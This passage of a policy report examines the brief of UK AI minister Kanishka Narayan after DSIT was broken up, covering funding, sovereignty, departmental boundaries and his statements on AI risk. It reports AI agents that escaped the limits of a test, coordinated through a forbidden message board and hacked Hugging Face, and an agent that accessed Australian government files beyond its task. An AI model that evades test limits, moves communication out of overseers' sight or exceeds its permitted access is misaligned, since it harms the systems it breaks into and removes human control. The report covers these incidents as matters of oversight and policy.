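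| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Help for small businesses and AI skills for workers |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Training chip designers |

HM Treasury also promised investment in chip design in Edinburgh and an AI "Centre of Excellence" in Manchester. The Edinburgh money probably includes the academy, though the Treasury did not explicitly link the two. The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) identifies the Manchester centre as a National Cyber Security Centre facility that will train the government's own cyber and AI specialists. Manchester employers may still benefit if some of those specialists later leave for the private sector.

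The same article lists £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, in addition to the £10 million a year for research on jobs. The Institute therefore has its own budget, whether or not it also receives the research money.

Healey's Budget on 28 October confirmed the £60 million for the fund, as Koopman reported, taking it to £560 million. The headline total for AI rose from more than £600 million in the announcement to more than £700 million in the Budget, with much of the increase coming from new security spending, including the unit for escaped AI agents. For British AI companies, the Budget mainly confirmed what the Treasury had already announced.

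### AI in science and in ordinary businesses

AI for science means helping researchers to make discoveries with AI. The government's November 2025 strategy for it came with up to £137 million. The strategy is to pay for things that a single laboratory could not easily afford, such as computing time, specialist staff and large datasets. At OpenBind, which Sovereign AI has supported, scientists measure how possible drugs attach to proteins and use the data to train models that predict which other molecules might work. Much of this part of Narayan's brief overlaps with the Research Resource and Sovereign AI, so he can bring the three together more easily than most ministers could.

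AI adoption across the economy is harder for the government to influence. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told Computer Weekly that over half of British engineering and technology firms had not adopted any of the advanced technologies covered by its research, including AI. Those firms have technical staff, so a small builder or care home is likely to be further behind.

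The government's main effort so far is a set of plans for particular industries, which government-appointed "AI Champions" wrote for presentation at a summit on 8 June 2026, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*. People who know an industry can identify which uses of AI are worth trying, but a plan does not pay for new software or retraining. The £30 million for local partnerships is more practical. It will go through mayoral strategic authorities, which exist only in England, so businesses in Narayan's Welsh constituency will have to seek support from the Welsh Government or the South Wales Growth Zone.

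### What "AI policy" covers

The government has not published a definition that distinguishes "AI policy" from the "AI strategy" in the Cabinet Office. The best clue is in the fact sheet on the July changes, which gave BIST the job of supporting new industries, from basic research to growing companies.

AI policy most likely covers the government's rules and programmes for AI in the wider economy, except those that went to the Cabinet Office or DCMS. Strategy covers the goals of the whole government and the order in which it pursues them. For example, whether Britain should depend less on American chips is a question of strategy, while the standard a British chip has to meet before the government buys it is one of policy.

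This distinction works for spending programmes but less well for legislation. A law on the most powerful AI models would place duties on companies, which suggests BIST would lead on it, but it would also rely on the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is in the Cabinet Office. Narayan would be involved either way, but Haigh and Reynolds would have to agree which of them would sponsor the bill.

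Sovereign AI is in the BIST half of the brief, but the Cabinet Office was the lead publisher of the press releases about OLIX and Fractile. BIST took the lead on the December chip contracts. Reynolds and Narayan both commented on the Fractile investment, so the overlap looks more like shared publicity than a dispute, though it makes it harder for an outsider to tell which department is responsible for what.

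### Three meanings of AI sovereignty

Ministers justify much of this spending by "sovereignty". In *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the government called its approach "pragmatic not isolationist" and accepted that some AI work would run abroad. What it wanted was the ability to act independently "where it matters most". In practice, people use the word for three different things:

- **Ownership:** British people or the British state own the company.
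- **Control of computing:** the government can make sure that essential users have computing power when there is not enough for everyone.
- **Legal protection:** a foreign government cannot use its own law to obtain the data or cut off the service.

Having one does not guarantee the others:

| Arrangement | British-owned? | Could the government secure computing for essential users? | Outside the reach of US law on data? |
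|---|---|---|---|
| A British start-up renting servers in London from an American cloud company | Yes | No | No |
| An American company's data centre in Wales that meets the Covenant | No | Partly | No |
| A British company running its own servers in Britain, with no American business | Yes | Only by agreement or new rules | Probably |
| A supercomputer in the AI Research Resource | Yes | Yes | Probably |

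Most of the programmes in Narayan's brief support British ownership of AI companies or computing power in Britain. The Sovereign AI fund buys shares in British companies, but those companies can have large foreign investors, as Fractile does. The Covenant and the Growth Zones bring computing power to Britain, but American companies can own the data centres. The Datatech Times reported an analysis in which only three of the ten best-funded companies in British sovereign AI clearly met its test. The article was drafted with AI from a company announcement, so it is weak evidence, but the result is plausible for an industry that raises much of its money abroad.

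#### The US Cloud Act

These programmes help least with legal protection. The Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it. Moving an American company's servers from Virginia to Bridgend therefore does not put the data beyond the reach of US authorities.

The British cloud company Civo told a House of Lords inquiry that such providers have no legal duty to tell customers about a request, and called this "a structural condition of the infrastructure". Civo competes with the American companies, but its basic point about the location of data is right. Encryption can protect stored files if only the customer has the key. It helps less with AI, because a model usually has to process unencrypted data.

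Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of the Act's implications for government data. That is a serious gap in a policy that ministers describe as sovereign, because without an assessment they cannot know which public services could safely use an American provider.

The Cloud Act is about handing over data, but people often confuse it with a "kill switch", the fear that a US president could order American companies to stop serving Britain. Such a cut-off would more likely come through sanctions. Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would do this to Europe or the UK. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, thinks it could happen quickly in a dispute over trade or Greenland. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the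 International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. The risk is therefore more than theoretical, though cutting off one official is a much smaller step than cutting off an ally of 70 million people.

#### The Council for Science and Technology's advice

The Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts that advises the prime minister, takes a broader view of sovereignty. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the Council defines sovereignty as having enough influence over AI to make strategic choices and pursue the country's own priorities. Narayan received the advice in July, and it became public on 19 October.

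It recommended a national AI sovereignty plan, with coordinated decisions across government, investment in skills and data, work to earn public trust, and reliable access to the best models. It warned that without urgent action Britain could become a "high value AI customer", Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. Britain would then spend heavily on AI while others developed the technology and decided how it worked.

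The definition is useful because it does not require Britain to build everything itself. A country with a few products that others need, such as an efficient chip, has bargaining power even if it imports most of its AI models. The definition's weakness is that influence is hard to measure, so a government can claim progress whenever it announces an investment or signs an agreement with an American company.

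The government does not appear to have published a formal reply. The Treasury's package came out five days after the advice and covers some of the same ground, including skills and support for British companies. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the package lists separate sums, while the Council had asked for a plan showing how they fit together.

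## Where the brief ends: online safety, copyright and other shared decisions

Narayan was responsible for online safety and the Intellectual Property Office at DSIT, but lost both in Burnham's reshuffle. Other ministers also run several services that an AI minister might expect to control. The table shows who holds the main ones, based on the July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and later ministerial announcements.

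| Subject | Department | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Online safety, including policy on Ofcom's powers | DCMS | Ian Murray, under Lisa Nandy |
| Government Digital Service and its AI incubator | DCMS | Nandy |
| Digital identity | DCMS | Nandy |
| Intellectual Property Office | BIST | Chris McDonald, under Jonathan Reynolds |
| Cyber security policy | DCMS, with a second post in BIST | Baroness Lloyd |
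| Data protection regulator | Not named in the fact sheet | Not named |
| AI in hospitals, schools and the armed forces | Health, education and defence | The Secretary of State for each |

Murray had also been a minister at DSIT, so he knew some of the work, but the handover was abrupt. *Response from Sir Ian Cheshire to DSIT ministers* records that Cheshire, the new chair of Ofcom, met Kendall, Lloyd and Narayan on 7 July to discuss their priorities, at what he called "a key moment of change" for online safety. Two weeks later Kendall was out of government and Narayan was no longer responsible for online safety.

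Nandy makes the largest announcements herself. On 8 September, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she told MPs that Apple and Google had offered changes to make it harder for children to share nude images, but that these did not go far enough. She promised a law requiring major technology companies to build such protections into devices, though she would reconsider if the companies acted first. Narayan had explained an early version of this policy to the Commons in June. DCMS also leads on disinformation. The defence think tank RUSI, in *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, welcomed this as giving "coherence to a currently disparate portfolio".

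The AI incubator is a team of engineers who build AI tools for government. It moved to DCMS with the Government Digital Service, as Tom Loosemore, one of the Service's founders, pointed out in Tech Policy Press's *Burnham's first week redraws the map of UK tech governance*. Digital identity policy came to DCMS from the Cabinet Office, so Narayan would not have held it even if Burnham had moved nothing out of Narayan's new department.

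Chris McDonald is Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment, a joint post in BIST and the health department. The government confirmed on 21 August, in *New Minister with responsibility for IP* (2026), that he is responsible for intellectual property. CITMA, the professional body for trade mark attorneys, reports in *Government announces new IP Minister* (2026) that he also oversees science, the research funder UKRI and the Met Office. Its list of his predecessors shows that responsibility for intellectual property has changed hands 16 times since 2010, about once a year, so ministers rarely stay long enough to see a dispute like the one over AI and copyright settled.

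The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, matters to almost every use of AI on personal information. After the reshuffle, Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO, meaning oversee its funding and answer for it in Parliament. DCMS is the most likely, because its *About us* lists "ensuring that data is used responsibly" among its aims, though that aim doesn't name the ICO.

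The government has not published who has overall responsibility for AI in health, schools or defence either. Normally, each Secretary of State decides what AI their own department and its services use. McDonald's second post is in the health department, so he may be the natural contact for medical AI. The only relevant item in Narayan's list of responsibilities, in *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, is the general "public sector adoption".

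### How long the boundaries took to appear

Burnham abolished DSIT in a day, but the government needed at least two months to settle who had inherited all of its work.

Members of the House of Lords raised the matter first, with an urgent question in July. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, expected the new departments to take 12 months to settle down. He called this "an eternity in AI", equivalent to three generations of the most advanced models, and wanted assurances that the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI unit would not lose momentum. Baroness Anderson, for the government, confirmed where each would go and pointed to Narayan's seat at Cabinet, but neither point addressed the disruption Tarassenko was worried about.

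Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the changes meant that Britain would now concentrate on its strongest areas. He said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, while Britain was spending about £1.5 billion, or roughly 0.3% of that. Anderson replied that technology-led growth was a priority but did not say which areas the government would choose.

On 3 August, two weeks after Burnham took office, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy. According to *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026), she noted that the government had not yet announced the new ministerial portfolios. Ministers had also not confirmed the press's list of where DSIT teams were going, which left thousands of civil servants unsure of their future department. She asked whether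 online safety and digital infrastructure would still have dedicated ministers, and gave the three Secretaries of State until 21 August to reply.

They replied on 8 September, 18 days late. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government had still not settled where a small number of policy areas and corporate functions would go, and hoped to finish by the end of the month. The letter clarified part of the overlap between Narayan's two departments. The Cabinet Office has overall AI strategy, while BIST keeps some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure. This is a more useful guide than the headings on his official page, but the word "including" leaves it unclear who is responsible for regulation.

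The page with Narayan's brief doesn't show when his list of responsibilities was published. The list must have appeared after 3 August, when Onwurah wrote that portfolios were still to come, and it was online by 23 November. He therefore spent at least his first two weeks as a minister attending Cabinet without a published list of responsibilities. Lloyd waited longer, as her official page, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, gave her new title but still listed no responsibilities on 14 August, more than three weeks after her appointment.

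A minister can work without a published list of his responsibilities, since officials can tell him privately what he covers. Its absence is a bigger problem for people outside government, who do not know whom to lobby, write to or blame.

### Five cases

#### A chatbot harms a child

If a chatbot encourages a 13-year-old to hurt herself, Ofcom first has to establish whether the Online Safety Act covers the service. If it does, Ofcom can investigate and fine the company. If it does not, Nandy decides what happens next, because she now holds the power to extend the Act to more chatbots. Murray would probably do much of the detailed work. Neither of them can tell Ofcom what to conclude about a particular company.

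This is the most likely of the five cases to affect an ordinary family. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with about two-thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

Changing what companies have to do takes time even when everyone agrees. Ofcom writes codes of practice, which set out measures a company can take to meet its duties under the Act. A minister then lays the codes before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. On 16 November, Murray laid amendments to four codes and a new code on technology that searches for illegal content (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). These could take effect about two months later at the earliest. Narayan had laid a change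 on intimate images in June.

Ofcom is also stretched. Cheshire told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that the regulator had added 450 people for online safety and would need more for the social media ban. He said his head of legal was in court that week, one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He also said that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it reached the limits of the Act. Nandy would have to consider any such request, and the Treasury would have a say if granting it cost money.

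Narayan has only a small part in this. He could ask the AI Security Institute to study how models respond to distressed children, or argue for tighter rules when Cabinet discusses them. The company that made the chatbot may well deal with him on other business, since a large AI developer now talks to Narayan about model testing and data centres, and to Murray and Ofcom about children. When Narayan was responsible for both subjects, he could raise a child-safety complaint in a meeting about investment, but now he would first need a briefing from another department.

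#### A developer trains a model on copyrighted books

If a company copies a novelist's books to train a model without permission, the novelist's main remedy is to sue, so a court decides the case, not a minister. The Intellectual Property Office advises the government on the law. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *New UK minister for IP, Chris McDonald, wins industry welcome for experience*, notes that McDonald also oversees the Copyright Tribunal, but the tribunal handles disputes over licensing terms, not ordinary claims of copying.

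Ministers could change the law that decides such cases but have so far chosen not to. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for an opt-out system and did not replace it. British law allows copying for computer analysis in non-commercial research but has no general exception for companies that train commercial models.

On 27 August the government gave its fullest statement on copyright since the reshuffle. It was replying to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. The government accepts that greater transparency can help authors assert their rights and does not rule out such a duty, but it first wants to finish a review of how creators can control the use of their work online. It will not change copyright law unless it is confident that the changes are workable and support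 the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. Those conditions are hard to meet because the creative industries and AI companies have disagreed about nearly every proposal so far.

BIST signed that reply, which is the best evidence that it speaks for the government on the subject. McDonald is the department's minister for intellectual property, so he and Reynolds are the most likely to decide on any new law. Murray, as minister for the creative industries, represents writers and musicians within government. Narayan is responsible for "AI policy" in the same department as McDonald and would argue for developers, or at least explain what they could realistically disclose.

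All of this is inference, and MPs who follow the subject closely could not tell who was in charge either. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, told Murray in a letter published as *AI and copyright* (2026) that it was "unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility". She also listed work that appeared to be late. The government had planned a consultation for summer 2026 on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice, and she asked when it would start. She also asked whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would produce its interim report that autumn. She gave Murray until 30 October to reply.

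The split helps Narayan in one way, because he can now promote the AI industry while McDonald deals with the compromise. At DSIT, whatever he said was likely to disappoint one side.

#### A department wants an AI assistant for its staff

If the Department for Work and Pensions wanted an AI assistant to summarise long case files, the Work and Pensions Secretary would decide whether to have one. The department's own digital team would buy or build it, perhaps with help from the Government Digital Service and the incubator. If the files contained personal information, the department would also have to comply with data protection law, which the ICO enforces.

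Narayan's job is to make this happen more often, through the AI Taskforce. But the July fact sheet makes DCMS responsible for modernising government through the Government Digital Service, and DCMS describes itself as "the digital centre of government". If Narayan wanted the incubator's one spare team of engineers to work on benefits and Nandy wanted them to work on museums or broadband, she would have the stronger claim, because they work for her department.

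The separation of AI from digital policy is the hardest of his boundaries to justify. The boundary with online safety is easier to defend, because online safety is a different subject from AI growth and a regulator does much of the work. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) criticised the separation of AI from digital policy because an AI assistant for civil servants depends on the same data, software and contracts as the rest of a department's computer systems. Officials can still work together across departments, and the incubator has good reason to cooperate with the minister who wants its products used.

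#### A data centre needs planning consent and grid power

A developer needs both planning permission and an electricity connection, which are decided separately. In England, the local council usually decides on planning permission. The Housing Secretary can take over an important case or decide an appeal, though a junior planning minister often does this on the Housing Secretary's behalf. The devolved governments have the equivalent role in Scotland and Wales. The National Energy System Operator manages the queue for electricity connections, a network company builds the line, and the regulator Ofgem oversees the companies. The Energy Secretary sets the policy.

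Narayan has more influence here than in the first three cases, although he grants neither consent. As chair of the Covenant's Ministerial Control Centre, he can bring the relevant ministers together and press for a project to move up the list. His influence is greater over the grid than over planning, because a minister deciding a planning case must judge it on published policy and the evidence. A private word from a colleague could give objectors grounds to challenge the decision in court.

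If the site were in south Wales, Narayan would be dealing with Welsh ministers on planning and British ministers on most of the grid.

#### A new model proves able to attack computer networks

In July 2026, before Narayan's brief appeared, several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. According to Onwurah's letter to Narayan of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the agents had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to use. She asked him what the government had concluded from the incident, what companies had to report, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

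She was right to send those questions to Narayan, since this case falls most clearly within his brief. The AI Security Institute would test the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre would warn organisations and help them defend themselves. Narayan would bring the Institute's findings to Haigh and the rest of the government, and could ask the developer to delay the release or restrict access to the model.

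He could only ask the developer to keep such a model off the market, because no Act gives a minister a specific power to require it. The cyber security bill that Narayan took through committee would not let ministers order an AI developer to withdraw a model either. Which minister decides therefore depends on the issue. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, would be involved if criminals or a hostile state used the model. Lloyd covers cyber security policy, and The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* reported that her reappointment was a sign of continuity.

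In a serious case the decision would go to Burnham. The AI Security Institute can contact the prime minister directly, as it did when it wrote to him on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). No 10 published the letter the next day. Narayan's main advantage in such a crisis would be that he is already responsible for the Institute, knows the companies and attends Cabinet.

### How MPs question him

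Commons committees normally match government departments. According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, when a prime minister creates or renames a department, MPs either convert the existing committee or add a new one to the list in Standing Order No. 152. After July the Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is now the main committee that questions Narayan.

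Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the regulation of AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later and agreed to meet the committee in October. He also denied sending his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and said he had published an article in The Times instead. He replied from his Cabinet Office address, which suggests that he does not divide his correspondence strictly between his two departments.

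The committee opened a long inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in October. At its first hearing, on 13 October, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the AI Security Institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. The Institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the committee is already looking beyond the department it oversees. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally examines the Cabinet Office and could also call Narayan.

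Onwurah's committee continued after its department was broken up, and is now called the Science and Technology Committee. On 15 September it took evidence on the break-up from six witnesses, including Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government and Sir Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society. Its remit spans departments, which suits AI, but it can no longer rely on one minister to answer all its questions.

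Onwurah's September letter to Narayan shows the difficulty, because it needed two separate replies. She asked about the Hugging Face incident and about Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and was taking a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026) answered the second question, because BIST sponsors ARIA and ARIA is in his brief. He said that Clifford had since resigned and would leave by 6 November, and that ARIA should not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in the meantime. He added that the AI minister would reply separately on safety.

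Committees can reduce this problem by working together, as when Onwurah joined Dinenage's committee as a guest for its questioning of Ofcom on 20 October. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly found that many regulators deal with some of the harms AI causes, but that no single body coordinates them.

Departments take turns answering oral questions in the Commons. Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows Nandy answering for DCMS on 12 November. MPs need to ask Narayan about data centres in BIST's session and about the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office's. Questions about children and chatbots belong in the DCMS session, where Narayan does not answer. MPs can submit written questions on most sitting days, but these also go to a department, which may transfer them to another. On urgent matters, an MP can ask the Speaker to summon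 a minister that day, though the government chooses which minister to send.

Narayan cannot answer in the Lords because he is an MP, so ministers such as Anderson speak for his brief there. Only the prime minister answers for all three departments, and the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, questions him. He wrote to the committee about AI on 30 November (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

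## Narayan's views on AI risk, growth and legislation

Since July 2026 Narayan has talked far more about the dangers of AI than he did before, but he has not promised a law on the most capable models. In February he wanted British founders to build and own more AI. By October he was warning the country to expect a serious cyber attack and telling developers to hold back systems they could not control. His position on legislation has changed much less, and by early December the government did not appear to have announced a bill.

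### The February speech to founders

On 10 February 2026, while still a junior minister at DSIT, Narayan spoke to start-up founders at the London AI Hub. The official text, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026), begins with the Victorian designer William Morris. Morris despised the cheap factory goods at the Great Exhibition of 1851 but did not reject machinery; he wanted "the machine [to] be the servant of the craftsman". Narayan said start-ups and politicians now faced the same question.

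His answer was mainly economic. He argued that Britain could not expect much influence over technology until it owned more of it, and that the country had missed the most profitable years for technology companies partly because it did not value people who took risks. He promised to showcase successful founders every year and hoped to name a British "trillion-dollar founder" within five years. He also wanted the gains to spread beyond a few cities, and cited about £28 billion of investment in AI Growth Zones and a target of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030.

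He gave the state a large role in this. His main example was Inmos, a chip company in Bristol and Newport that a Labour government backed with £50 million in 1978. Inmos did not survive, but its Welsh factory led to a group of chip firms that still employs people there. Narayan presented his own chip policy as a continuation of that work. The example partly supports him, since public money can build skills even when the company fails, but it also shows the risk of failure.

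Narayan said little about safety in the speech. He used the word "risk" about ten times, always in reference to money, careers or politics. The harms he mentioned were Grok's sexualised images and the fear of losing jobs to AI. He cited the AI Security Institute as a producer of free software for testing models, in support of his promise that Britain would be the home of open source AI talent. He did not mention legislation on AI.

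### How he ranked the risks in September

By Labour's conference in late September, AI agents had got into government systems abroad, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan responded that when people in the laboratories are very worried, "you have to take that seriously" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

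He did not share the worry in that form. He was most concerned about cyber attacks. He also worried that AI tools would increase "biochemical risk" as they spread, and that models sometimes went beyond what humans had asked of them. But he thought getting from these risks to a threat to human existence took "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe".

This ranking affects which policies make sense. A government can prepare for cyber attacks by fixing its own systems and planning for failures. If a developer loses control of a model, better-protected British networks would help, but the most important safeguards would have to be inside the company. Someone who ranks cyber attacks first can therefore be fairly comfortable with funding defence and placing no new duties on developers. Narayan did admit that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". In May, when MPs doubted that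 voluntary testing was enough, he had defended the Institute's record.

On 1 October, Narayan said he wanted the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism", meaning uncritical enthusiasm, and "doomerism", the expectation of catastrophe, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). As the headline suggests, he thought Westminster was leaning towards doomerism.

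That was where most of the political pressure was coming from. Two weeks earlier, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that could outdo humans and escape their control (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

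### The claim that superintelligence is already banned

At a Politico event during the conference, Narayan responded to calls for a ban on superintelligence by saying that Britain had in effect already banned it, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) set out Narayan's two reasons in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* and asked lawyers about them.

His first reason was that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence. That may well be true now, but his own policies are meant to change it. At the same event he put British capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he hoped it would reach a higher single-digit figure by 2030. DSIT had already estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, so it is unclear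 how much capacity Britain could add before the shortage stopped being a safeguard.

The second was copyright. He said "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" if it uses the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit but are unlikely to be committing a crime.

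Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, Getty accepted at trial that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped its claim about training. The High Court rejected a further claim because the model did not store copies of Getty's pictures. Under that ruling, a company that trained a model in California would not infringe copyright merely by bringing it into Britain to offer to customers.

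Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous model. It exists to protect authors, and the government could weaken it for reasons unrelated to safety. Buyers said that Britain had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", only general emergency powers and rules for particular industries, such as medical devices and finance.

### The Imperial College speech

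Narayan gave his fullest account of AI safety on 12 October, at Imperial College London's Base One. He said that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and no longer spoke of superintelligence as something Britain had banned. People needed machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge", he told the audience. He also said Burnham had given him a seat at Cabinet because Britain took AI seriously.

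Narayan began with the factory inspectors of 1833, using them to argue for expert institutions as well as laws. Their history also supports the case for legislation. The Act that created the inspectors limited children's working hours, and they could punish mill owners who broke it, whereas the AI Security Institute has no law to enforce.

Narayan cited the ban on AI-made intimate images and the planned social media ban for under-16s as proof that the government acts decisively "wherever new harms emerge". Both rely on legal duties, and both followed harm that had already happened. Acting afterwards can work when a harm affects people one at a time and the law can later reduce it, but it is a weaker plan for the attacks and accidents he was warning about.

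Narayan would not promise workers that he would stop change, but he said the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". He attached no sum, scheme or measure to this promise in that passage. If an insurer in Cardiff replaced half its claims staff with AI, the promise could mean retraining, higher benefits, a tax on the insurer or advice at the jobcentre. Other ministers hold the budgets for nearly all of these. In February he had given a number, the 10 million workers with AI skills, but training does not help people if no employer wants their new skills.

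Narayan also said that Britain could not be "an isolated island" because developers openly distribute increasingly capable models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download them, run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the British government could not recall those copies.

This is a good argument against relying on national law alone, but it applies less to companies that keep control of their models and sell access to them. Britain can set conditions for those companies even if they are American, as it already does for social networks under the Online Safety Act. The most discussed case that month involved such a company. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had accessed files on an Australian government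 Medicare portal. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, but did not tell Australian officials until September. A duty to report such incidents could have shortened that delay.

Narayan warned that a major attack of the same sort on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (quoted in Carrillo). This standard is stricter than anything in his February speech, but developers would decide for themselves whether their control was adequate, and he announced no penalty for getting it wrong.

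By the end of November the Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyber attack, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The advice is sensible for anyone who can follow it, since they could still buy food if one bank stopped working.

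### What he has promised on legislation

Narayan has chosen his words on legislation carefully, and none of them commits him to a bill on the most capable models:

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | His position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Questions in the Commons | Did not say whether there would be a bill |
| 23 September | Letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee | "The full range of potential interventions" was under consideration |
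| Late September | Labour conference | Would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |
| 12 October | Imperial College speech | "We will legislate wherever necessary" |

Narayan's October statement is the strongest, but it does not commit him to introducing legislation, because it depends on the word "necessary", which he did not define. Newspapers could still easily take it as a promise.

Narayan has neither promised nor ruled out compulsory testing before release, a power to stop a release, or a duty on developers to report incidents. He told Byrne that the government was examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond, which could mean a new law or none. Woollacott reported in October that the government was looking at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. That review could lead to a reporting duty, but has not so far.

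The one bill the government promises to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Narayan had taken through its Commons committee and was in the House of Lords in October. The organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security. The bill therefore places duties mainly on organisations that might be attacked. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not have to do so on that basis alone.

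The bill as it stood would not have covered the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions either. The government now plans an amendment that commits it only to reviewing whether government services should come under the new rules.

### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Prime Minister Andy Burnham took the lead on the subject on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee and also wrote to it. Byrne, who was questioning him, published a transcript. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read out parts of a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. In it, the Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Institute stressed that it was "highly uncertain" about this.

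Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, which supports Narayan's ranking of the risks. Some of the rise could come from people looking harder for signs of AI, but probably not all of it.

He called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
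- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could fairly easily turn the points on reporting and independent checks into law, for example by requiring reports within a set time and giving inspectors a right of access. The first guardrail is harder to legislate, because nobody yet has a reliable way to guarantee control of a very capable model. The last guardrail conflicts with open distribution, since a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them. Narayan's February promise to open source developers could become awkward if the government takes this guardrail seriously.

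None of the four is binding. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models. The only bill in the announcement is the one on cyber security. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. If Haigh and Reynolds had to agree on a bill about advanced models, that committee would be an obvious place to do it.

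### The G20 plan

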